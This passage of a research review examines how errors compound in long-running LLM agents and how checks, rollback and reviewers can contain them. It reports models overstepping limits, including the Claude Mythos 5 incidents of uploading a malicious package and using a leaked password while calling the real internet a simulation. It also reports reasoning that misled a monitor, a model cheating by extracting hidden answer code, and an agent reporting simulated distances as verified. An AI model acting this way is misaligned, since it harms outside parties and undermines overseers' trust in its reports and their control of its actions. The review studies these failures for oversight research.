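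When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, the model lost even this simple count in all 20 runs. A list of the codes seen so far helped it spot duplicates but also made it lose count in all 20 runs. In a shorter test of 200 steps, the irrelevant text caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the reminder before each message prevented all of these errors, but with neutral text of the same length instead, 19 runs had errors.

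A single reminder was much less reliable. Serval gave it once, right after the first counting error, in each of the 15 runs that had an error. In five of those runs, the model continued from its own wrong number and never recovered. In four it recovered and stayed correct, and in another four it recovered but later lost count again. In the other two, it went wrong again almost at once or the run ended too soon to tell. The model's own earlier replies apparently make a correction less effective. The reminder also came from a program that had access to the true count, which a real agent's program may not have.

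In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a language model computed MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. The paper presents this as evidence against a pessimistic reading of Sinha and colleagues. The arithmetic became reliable only when the model did each basic operation several times and the program took the most common answer. This keeps many errors out of the record, but it can't correct one that is already there.

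Serval's duplicate test shows that errors can become more frequent without self-conditioning. Counting each run only up to its first duplicate error, the model made such errors at about 0.2% of steps in the first half and 1.1% in the second. For codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, it missed no more repeats late in the run than early on. The extra errors came from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier and from new codes that the model mistook for old ones. The rate rose from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385 even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. The five later errors are a small sample, but earlier mistakes can't have caused them.

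### What real agent runs can show

Several papers report that agents make more errors late in a run or right after another error. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. For example, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that accuracy per step falls from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, but this could be because the later steps are harder.

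The largest collection is in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. Most of the tasks were software repairs or work in a computer terminal, and every step in those runs has a label. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

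A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce these ratios even if no mistake caused another. Suppose 7% of runs are so hard that the agent gets half of all steps wrong, while in the rest it gets 1% wrong, and that mistakes have no influence on later steps. A wrong step would then follow another wrong step 40% of the time and a correct step 3% of the time, almost exactly the figures for software repair. Real runs are surely less extreme, so some of the increase is probably cause and effect, but we can't determine how much from the ratios.

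Rahman and colleagues also had language models judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share judged new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This suggests that carried-over errors are a large part of the problem in long runs. For instance, if an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed, several later commands may fail because of that, even if the agent has not become more error-prone.

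Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agents by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They searched for cases where the agent kept repeating a mistake or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier outputs. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning played a part in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% in the WebShop shopping task and 48% in the household game ALFWorld. These failures are only possible cases, because an agent can also repeat an action when it has no better idea, and the notes don't show what it would have done if its history had contained no mistakes.

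### How often agents recover

Self-conditioning does less damage if agents soon notice and repair their mistakes. Published recovery rates range from less than a fifth to more than half, partly because researchers define recovery differently. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge Qwen3-8B's runs on tool-use and customer-service tasks. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from agents using desktop programs and websites, and three researchers checked every label. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) covers frontier agents that control robots directly.

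| Source | Agents and tasks | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Cai | Qwen3-8B, tools and customer service | A later step repairs the wrong one | 19% of wrong steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Several model families, mostly software and terminal | The agent still completes the task | 31% of runs with a first mistake |
| Duan and colleagues | GPT-5, websites | The error no longer blocks the task | 33% of errors |
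| Duan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, mostly desktop programs | The error no longer blocks the task | 55% of errors |
| *AgentRoboCritic* | Frontier agents, robots | The agent overcomes the failure by the end of the episode | 58% of failures |

The lowest correction rate comes from a small model that made errors in 84% of its runs and fully corrected only 14% of those. Training it on examples of recovery helped a little. Li and Cai's method raised the share of repaired steps by 2.5 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning.

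Better models recover from their errors more often. On tasks where every model made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of them and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44%. Many of these errors were minor, such as typing into the wrong field, and the typical recovery took two steps. Recovering from only some of the errors in a run brought little benefit. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none.

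*Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports less encouraging results for agents that use computers. Its test repeats the same later actions from the recovered state and accepts the recovery only if they lead to the same results. The agents seldom tried to recover by themselves, and when they did, they often failed this stricter test.

Feedback from the environment seems to matter more than whether the agent notices its mistake unaided. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still completed the task 72% of the time, because a failed test or error message revealed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. Agents working in the terminal usually noticed that something was wrong but completed only 19% of tasks. Those tasks may have been harder, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. When nothing visibly broke, agents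 caught their mistake in only about one run in seven.

If errors in the record lead to more errors, successful repairs might also lead to more repairs. Duan and colleagues found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time.

That may be right, but some types of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that has fixed one error has probably met an easy type. If agents could fix half of all error types 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time, they would recover from about 75% of same-type errors after one success, even if they learned nothing. A better comparison would be with same-type errors that followed a failed repair, or with runs from which a researcher had removed the earlier repair. The 200 same-type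 pairs also show that fixing a mistake often doesn't stop the agent from making it again.

### Mistakes that outlast the task

Some agents keep a memory from one task to the next, so a mistake can outlast the context it was made in. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this could happen even if someone deletes the original mistake. An agent draws a wrong rule from its experience and stores it. On a later task it follows the rule, so the record of that task contains actions based on it. When the agent next looks through its records for lessons, it may draw the same wrong rule again.

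Agents practiced for ten rounds on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a set of simulated science experiments). One version wrote new advice for each task from records of past tasks and then discarded it, while another stored the advice for reuse. The table shows their success on new tasks.

| Model | Task | Discards advice | Stores advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
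| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the advice improved results in all four cases, by far the most for the weaker model. Memory itself also helped. On average across three models, including Gemma-4-31B, and all three tasks, a simple agent without memory succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 49% for agents that stored only rules, 54% for agents that stored only records of past tasks, and 60% for agents that wrote temporary advice from those records. The records are closer to the original data than the rules are, so going back to them resembles direct forecasting, although they also contain any mistakes the agent made.

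The evidence that wrong rules lead to more wrong rules is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents did at least 5 percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most settings, rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from records influenced by a flagged rule. But both earlier and later rules for a difficult kind of task will look harmful simply because agents often fail at it. A more direct test would be to plant a known false rule, delete it after a few rounds and check whether it comes back.

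## What success rates by task length reveal about reliability

The experiments that planted errors in a model's record used short, simple tasks. Much more data exists on how often agents complete software tasks of different lengths. If an agent becomes more error-prone as a run goes on, its success rate should fall faster and faster as tasks get longer, so the curve of success against length might show signs of self-conditioning.

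### METR's time horizon

The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits the curve

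success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the decline.

In early 2025 the horizon of OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

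The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks. The new suite has longer ones, but most of its human completion times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in human completion times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizon that METR (2026) measured for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden code containing the expected answer.

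### A constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. He assumed that an agent has the same hazard in every minute of human time, which gives

success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

so the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This is the p^t formula with human minutes in place of turns.

An agent with a half-life of ten hours completes 25% of 20-hour tasks and 6% of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32 times the half-life, or 3.2 hours, and its 99% horizon is about nine minutes. The hazard would be constant if tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Ord took the constant-hazard model's good fit as a hint that agents of the time rarely recovered from their mistakes.

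The model fit the data only roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, while the model predicts 0.32. Ord attributed the difference to noise and called for a formal comparison of the two curves.

The human professionals clearly did not fit a constant hazard rate. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. Ord calculates that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% for the 12-hour tasks, but he halves the success rate each time the length doubles, when he should square it. Twelve hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so the correct prediction is about 0.4%, and people exceeded it by even more than Ord's comparison suggests.

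### Hazards that seem to fall

Later analyses used the Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), which lets the hazard change with length; s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls with length if κ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. According to Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Fergus Hamilton fitted this curve in January 2026 and found a κ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Ord then changed his mind and concluded in February that agents' hazards "systematically decline as the task goes on".

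If κ is 0.7, the agent with the ten-hour horizon completes 32% of 20-hour tasks and 16% of 40-hour tasks, instead of 25% and 6%. Taken literally, this would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail in each hour as it gets further into a task, whereas self-conditioning should make it more likely to fail.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so the fourth-hour hazard read from the curve is the drop in success between three-hour tasks and a different set of four-hour tasks. Ord warned in a 2025 footnote that mixing tasks with different constant hazards would make the combined hazard appear to fall. Zhao's analysis shows the extent of this problem.

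Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The table shows two invented agents. On both kinds of task, the first agent's hazard, or risk of failing in the next hour, stays constant, while the second's rises with every hour.

| Hour | First agent, easy | First agent, hard | Second agent, easy | Second agent, hard | Success at this length, either agent | Hazard read from the curve |
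|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% | 1% | 49% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 5% | 45% | 3% | 52% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 45% | 5% | 56% | 51% | 15% |
| 4 | 5% | 45% | 6% | 61% | 45% | 12% |

Both agents have the same success rate at every task length, and the hazard seems to fall by half for both. It falls because runs on hard tasks fail early. For the first agent, 84% of the runs that survive three hours are on easy tasks, so the average hazard in the fourth hour mostly reflects easy tasks.

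Zhao proves a general result for METR's curve. If each task's success follows a Weibull curve with the same exponent k, and tasks differ only in how large their hazard is, then any k at or above the fitted steepness β can reproduce METR's curve exactly, given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks. A β of 0.8 is therefore compatible with hazards that fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply. The curve can rule out a sharply falling hazard but never a rising one, however much data METR collects. It shows whether the hazard rises or falls only when β is above 1, because k must then be above 1 too, which means the hazard rises. Readers can check this from the two published horizons, since β is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

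Tasks of similar length can differ widely in how reliably a model completes them. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

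### What a second run adds

Comparing two runs of a one-hour task with one run of a two-hour task of the same kind can show how an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at each moment if it hasn't already failed, changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed in both short runs as in the long one. If the hazard rises, two short successes are more likely than one long success, because the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first. If the hazard falls, two short successes are less likely, because the agent has to get through the risky opening twice.

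Both invented agents complete 60.3% of two-hour tasks, but they differ in how often they succeed twice on the same task. The first agent succeeds twice on 60.3% of one-hour tasks, and the second on 62.0%. On two-hour tasks, these rates fall to 45.3% and 49.1%, compared with a single-run success rate of 45.3% on four-hour tasks. The differences are small, so the test needs many tasks.

Zhao reduces this to one number per model, which is easiest to read as a length ratio. The ratio is how many times longer a task must be for one run's chance of success to fall to the chance that two runs both succeed at the original length. A constant hazard gives a ratio of 2. A ratio below 2 is evidence that the average hazard since the start of the task does not stay level or fall as the task goes on, though the hazard need not rise at every point.

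Zhao's fitted values imply that at GPT-5's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, two runs both succeed 45% of the time, while a single run on a task twice as long succeeds only 32% of the time.

### Two releases of METR's data

METR has published the individual runs in two releases, with 170 and 228 tasks. Zhao analysed both, and called a model "frontier" if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes. Runs launched together may share a server fault, which would make them succeed or fail together and could be mistaken for a rising hazard. The table therefore uses only Zhao's estimates from pairs of runs in different batches, converted into length ratios.

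| Release | Model | Length ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15–1.70 |
| First | o3 | 1.31 | 1.13–1.70 |
| First | GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09–1.45 |
| First | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12–1.73 |
| First | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02–1.52 |
| Second | Claude 4 Opus | 1.59 | 1.29–2.28 |
| Second | o3 | 1.38 | 1.16–1.84 |
| Second | GPT-5 | 1.36 | 1.17–1.76 |
| Second | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.43 | 1.21–1.95 |
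| Second | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.21–2.07 |

In the first release, all five intervals lie below 2. For o3 and GPT-5, β was also slightly above 1, so the single-run curve already suggested a rising hazard. None of Zhao's main analyses, in either release, produced an interval entirely above 2, which would have indicated a falling hazard. This doesn't rule out falling hazards, but it removes much of the support for Hamilton and Ord's conclusion.

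The results from the second release are less clear. Three of the five intervals in the table lie below 2. With all pairs of runs, nine of ten frontier models have intervals below 2, but none did when Zhao looked separately at the tasks that people had been timed on and the tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, which could explain this change, but the typical ratio across all models also rose, from 1.58 for the full set to 1.72 for timed tasks and 1.97 for estimated ones. A ratio of 1.97 is very close to what a constant hazard would give, so pooling the two kinds of task may have created part of the effect. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent test of the first, and METR (2026) suggests that the tasks it added differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

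These conclusions depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Runs from different batches must be independent once the task is fixed, and METR's choice of which tasks to run more often must not distort the mix. METR's formula must describe the single-run curve well. The proportion of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, or the result can be badly misleading. Suppose 50% of the first agent's one-hour tasks are hard, but 70% of its two-hour tasks are. It then completes only 48% of two-hour tasks, far below its 60% rate of double success at one hour, so its hazards appear to rise even though they are constant. Random errors in the human times have the opposite effect, because they flatten the curve and make the ratio look larger.

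Even if all these assumptions hold, a ratio below 2 describes what happens within a run only if a four-hour task is like a two-hour task continued for two more hours. Otherwise, it may just mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time humans need. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. An agent that never changed during a run would therefore seem to have a low hazard up to half an hour and a higher one afterwards.

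Success rates by task length can't establish whether self-conditioning is occurring. A rising hazard rate could result from self-conditioning, but also from longer contexts, errors carried forward from earlier steps, or later parts of the work being harder. A falling hazard rate wouldn't rule out self-conditioning either, because the mixture of tasks could hide its effect.

### Tasks longer than any tested

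Within the tested range of task lengths, a deployer with similar tasks can use the success rates directly, regardless of what produced them. Beyond that range, the prediction depends on the assumed curve. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The β of 0.67 is about what Zhao found for GPT-5.2.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 20-hour tasks | 40-hour tasks | 100-hour tasks |
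|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 1.4 minutes | 2.0 hours | 32% | 16% | 3% |
| METR's formula, β = 0.67 | 37 seconds | 1.3 hours | 39% | 28% | 18% |

At 20 hours the curves are too close for a handful of long tasks to distinguish them. At 100 hours the highest prediction is about 180 times the lowest. The safest inference is that the agent will probably succeed no more often on longer tasks of the same kind than on the longest ones tested. Estimates of high reliability are just as uncertain. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

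When the first invented agent has survived three hours, its task is probably easy, but if the task is hard, the agent still has a 45% chance of failing in the next hour. The falling curve is therefore also not evidence to a deployer that an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

The kind of task can matter more than the choice of curve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while the companies' own work is messier. Success rates also depend on what counts as one task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so when a long job splits into independent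 pieces, the relevant success rate is that of the individual pieces.

### The same task at several lengths

Recording when each run fails helps, but it doesn't remove the mixture problem. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave eight older models up to 20 chances to take a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one, and recorded the step at which each took it. Of 84,540 runs, 6.2% ended with the small reward at the first step, and about 0.7% of the remaining runs did at each later step. But these totals combine different models and personas, including some that craved the reward, so the rate may have fallen because runs with the more impatient models or personas ended first. Taking the small reward is also a choice, not a mistake in carrying out a task.

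Zhao proposes testing shortened versions of the same task many times each. For example, researchers could take a four-hour programming job and score the work at one, two, three and four hours. With enough runs, each job gets its own curve, so differences between jobs can't produce a false trend.

Failures might become more common in the fourth hour just because that hour's work is harder. Researchers could check by starting fresh runs at the three-hour mark, with correct files and a short, accurate summary of the work so far. If these runs failed as often in the last hour as the continued ones, the work itself would be the cause, but if they failed less often, the cause would be the long record or the errors in it. Zhao also suggests giving some runs a full-length record without mistakes and others the same record with a few planted mistakes that the agent had already repaired, so that the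 files were correct in both groups. Any extra failures in the second group would be due to self-conditioning, since no wrong value would remain to carry forward.

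## Correcting and overseeing long runs

A fresh start with correct files and an accurate summary is also useful outside experiments. It is an external correction, in which information from outside the model's own outputs replaces or checks the model's assumptions. The rollout bound for world models gives an idea of the benefit. With a one-step error of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 1.1, the bound reaches 11.6 after 50 steps, but an exact observation every ten steps keeps it below 0.16.

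### Ways to correct a run and what they cost

The simplest correction is to observe again. A coding agent can rerun the tests, or reread a file instead of relying on its own earlier description. This takes time and money, and on a live system a test may have side effects, such as sending a real email. Each result also lengthens the context, and in Serval's counting task extra text alone made the model lose count.

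An agent can also leave some of the state to ordinary code. If a program kept the total in the running-total task, the model would not have to rewrite it every turn, and the model's addition errors could not carry forward. But someone has to decide in advance what the program should keep, which is easy for a count and hard for a customer's wishes. A file also preserves any wrong value written to it.

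Shortening the context removes old mistakes, but it also removes the agent's record of what it has done. A summary keeps part of that record, but the model writes the summary and can repeat a false conclusion while leaving out the evidence against it.

Another option is to split a long job into pieces and check each one independently. A fault that the check catches stays within its piece, and whoever works on the next piece never reads the failed attempts. However, every piece needs a correct description, and the results have to fit together. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, 59 of which came from teams in which a manager agent assembled a group of specialists. In ten of those 59, the manager gave the group a garbled or different task, so the specialists never saw the real question.

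### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, a job takes 100 steps, and any remaining error ruins the result. Without checks, the job succeeds 0.99^100 = 37% of the time. Now a reviewer examines the work after every ten steps. A ten-step segment is correct with probability q = 0.99^10 = 0.904. The reviewer catches a share d of the faulty segments, and the agent redoes those. The version that the reviewer finally accepts is correct with probability

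q / (q + (1 − q) · (1 − d))

With d = 0.9 this is 0.990, so all ten segments are correct about 90% of the time. The agent takes 109 steps on average because it repeats some segments. With d = 0.5, the job succeeds about 60% of the time and takes 105 steps on average. Catching 90% of faulty segments has nearly the same effect as cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step.

The interval between checks mainly affects the amount of work. The table keeps the detection rate at 90%.

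| Check after every | Success | Steps worked | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 90% | 101 | 101 |
| 10 steps | 90% | 109 | 11 |
| 50 steps | 88% | 155 | 3 |
| 100 steps | 85% | 233 | 2 |

If a check costs as much as five steps of work, checking every 20 to 25 steps is cheapest.

These figures assume that errors are independent, that the reviewer never rejects correct work, and that each redo starts from a clean state with the same 1% error rate. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of correct segments, the success rate falls only to 89%, but the work rises to 121 steps.

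Whether errors are independent across repeated attempts matters much more. An agent that misunderstood the task the first time will probably misunderstand it again. In the extreme case, the agent can never correct a faulty segment. The reviewer then keeps rejecting the segment until it misses the error, which takes ten attempts on average. The success rate stays at 37%, and the agent takes 186 steps instead of 100.

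Self-conditioning has no effect on success if rejected attempts are removed from the context before each redo, because the only faults left are ones the reviewer missed, and those have already ruined the job. It lowers success if rejected attempts stay in the context. Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 3% for the rest of the run once its context contains a faulty segment. If the reviewer catches 90% of faults, success then falls from 90% to 83%, and the work rises to 118 steps.

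A reviewer who reads the same faulty record as the agent may believe the same false statements. Suppose half of the faulty segments come from such statements, and the reviewer catches only 10% of those but 90% of the rest. The reviewer then catches 50% of faulty segments overall, and the success rate is 60%. Adding a second reviewer of the same kind raises the success rate only to 65%. Two reviewers who each missed a random half of the faulty segments would raise it to 77%.

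### Returning to a saved state

A clean redo requires a way to undo the failed attempt. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested a system that works as follows:

1. At each decision by the model, the system saves the context and the state of the files in the agent's working folder.
2. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it looks through a list of these saved points and picks one.
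3. The agent writes a note about what it learned from the failed attempt.
4. The system restores both the context and the files to the chosen point and adds the note, and the agent continues from there.

The system can't undo effects outside the working folder, such as a request to an online service.

The main test consisted of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement the work did not meet. A run ended when the agent had met every requirement or failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

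| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a monitor that can block actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start over, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to a chosen saved point, with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The second row suggests that false alarms can do far more harm than in the checkpoint calculation. A small model judged whether each action was safe, and the system also blocked an action when the small model's answer was unreadable. GPT-5.4 had to work around every block, and its success rate fell by nearly half.

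Returning to a chosen point can work better than continuing or starting over, as one task shows. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately broken for use in tests. It ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. The agent that continued made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. Starting over restored the originals but discarded the repairs, and none of 26 new attempts met all the requirements. The agent with the rewind system went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished the task.

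Zhuang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with one part of the system switched off at a time. Leaving the failed attempt in the context cut success from 87.8% to 65.9%. This resembles self-conditioning, but the context also described file changes that had been undone, which could confuse an agent in a different way. When only the context was rolled back, the agent's record didn't match its folder, and success was 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for simply continuing. Without the notes, success was 51.2%, probably because the agent repeated decisions that had already failed.

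The conditions favoured rollback because a reliable program reported every failure to the agent, which few real jobs offer, and many of the tasks involved operations that are hard to reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a standard set of terminal tasks, Zhuang and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 78.7% to 83.1%, and starting over lowered success to 70.8%. Rollback also failed to rescue most stuck runs. From 50 identical copies of failed runs, agents that could go back completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue.

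### Where faults entered in 95 failed runs

In the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In the 88 runs where they could measure the delay, the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, after another two thirds of the run had passed. The longest delay was 126 steps. In 42% of the runs, the fault was a wrong decision despite adequate information, and in 26% the agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran.

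In 68 runs, the records contained evidence against the error, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the error first appeared. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of the 68 runs, and in another 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent that had to verify the distances to some gyms noted that they were "simulated" but still reported them as verified.

Noticing a problem rarely helped. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, and in 34 runs, agents responded to some kind of trouble, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had led to the failed action, so the agent soon got stuck in the same way.

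For each run, Wang and colleagues listed the checks that could have detected the fault and reached the state it affected.

| Check | Could have reached the fault | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge reading the unused evidence | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Task and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Comparing beliefs with the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 40% | 14 runs |
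| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | none |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |
| Saved checkpoint | 1% | none |

Recording sources mainly helps against invented facts, because a program could reject any claim without one. A checkpoint scores low because it detects nothing by itself. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs, even if somebody had noticed the fault. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. AgentRewind's notes are meant to prevent such repetition, which is consistent with the large drop in success without them.

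Wang and colleagues didn't test any of these checks. The annotator, a Claude model, read complete runs that it knew had failed, and contradicting evidence is much easier to recognise in hindsight. A judge reading a run in progress doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The annotator agreed fairly well with human labels made for a related purpose, placing the fault within one step of them in 59% of cases.

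### When an agent explains the evidence away

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and find hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The false premise came from the people who set up the tests, and the models had many hours to notice that it was wrong.

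Over a run of 1,881 actions, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and used a security company's leaked password to get into the company's database. In its written reasoning throughout the run, it generally described the internet it had reached as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each tool output from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the context, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as such. For an unreleased research model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

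The fresh copies had not read the false statement about internet access either, so the gap combines the effect of that statement with the effect of everything the model wrote and did afterward.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even if that might cause harm. Replays from one decision point suggest that changing the belief would not have been enough to stop the model. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with the upload about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. Explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

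Corrections also lost their effect quickly. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context. When three more turns of the model's own activity followed the reminder, it stopped the model in only 40%. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already started. The test doesn't separate the effect of mistakes in the record from the effect of any other work on the plan.

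Replacing older context with a summary had mixed effects. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided on the upload, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By action 250, that share had fallen to about 15%. After the first summary, the model almost never acknowledged it. After the second, the share jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%.

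Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads records after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's run, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it had caused.

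Giving the agent a way to stop worked better in some situations. The research model's practice target shut down partway through, and the model started looking for it on the real internet. In replays, Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task if its environment had failed, and the model always stopped within four turns of finding the target gone. In replays from a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but the command to do so didn't work.

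Newer models made the same mistakes less often. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when their output stated that the environment was a simulation, which was true in these tests.

### Reviewing steps or predicting the outcome

A reviewer can oversee a run in progress either by examining each step or by estimating from the record so far whether the run will succeed. The second method is a direct forecast because the reviewer doesn't simulate the steps between the present and the outcome.

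Step review can stop a harmful action before it happens and shows where a fault arose, so the agent knows which saved point to return to. But each step can look acceptable even when the run as a whole does not. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier checks actions before they run. Anthropic estimates that this classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's attack looked like ordinary work on the exercise. False alarms also add up over a run. A reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of correct steps will flag at least one step in 63% of flawless 100-step runs.

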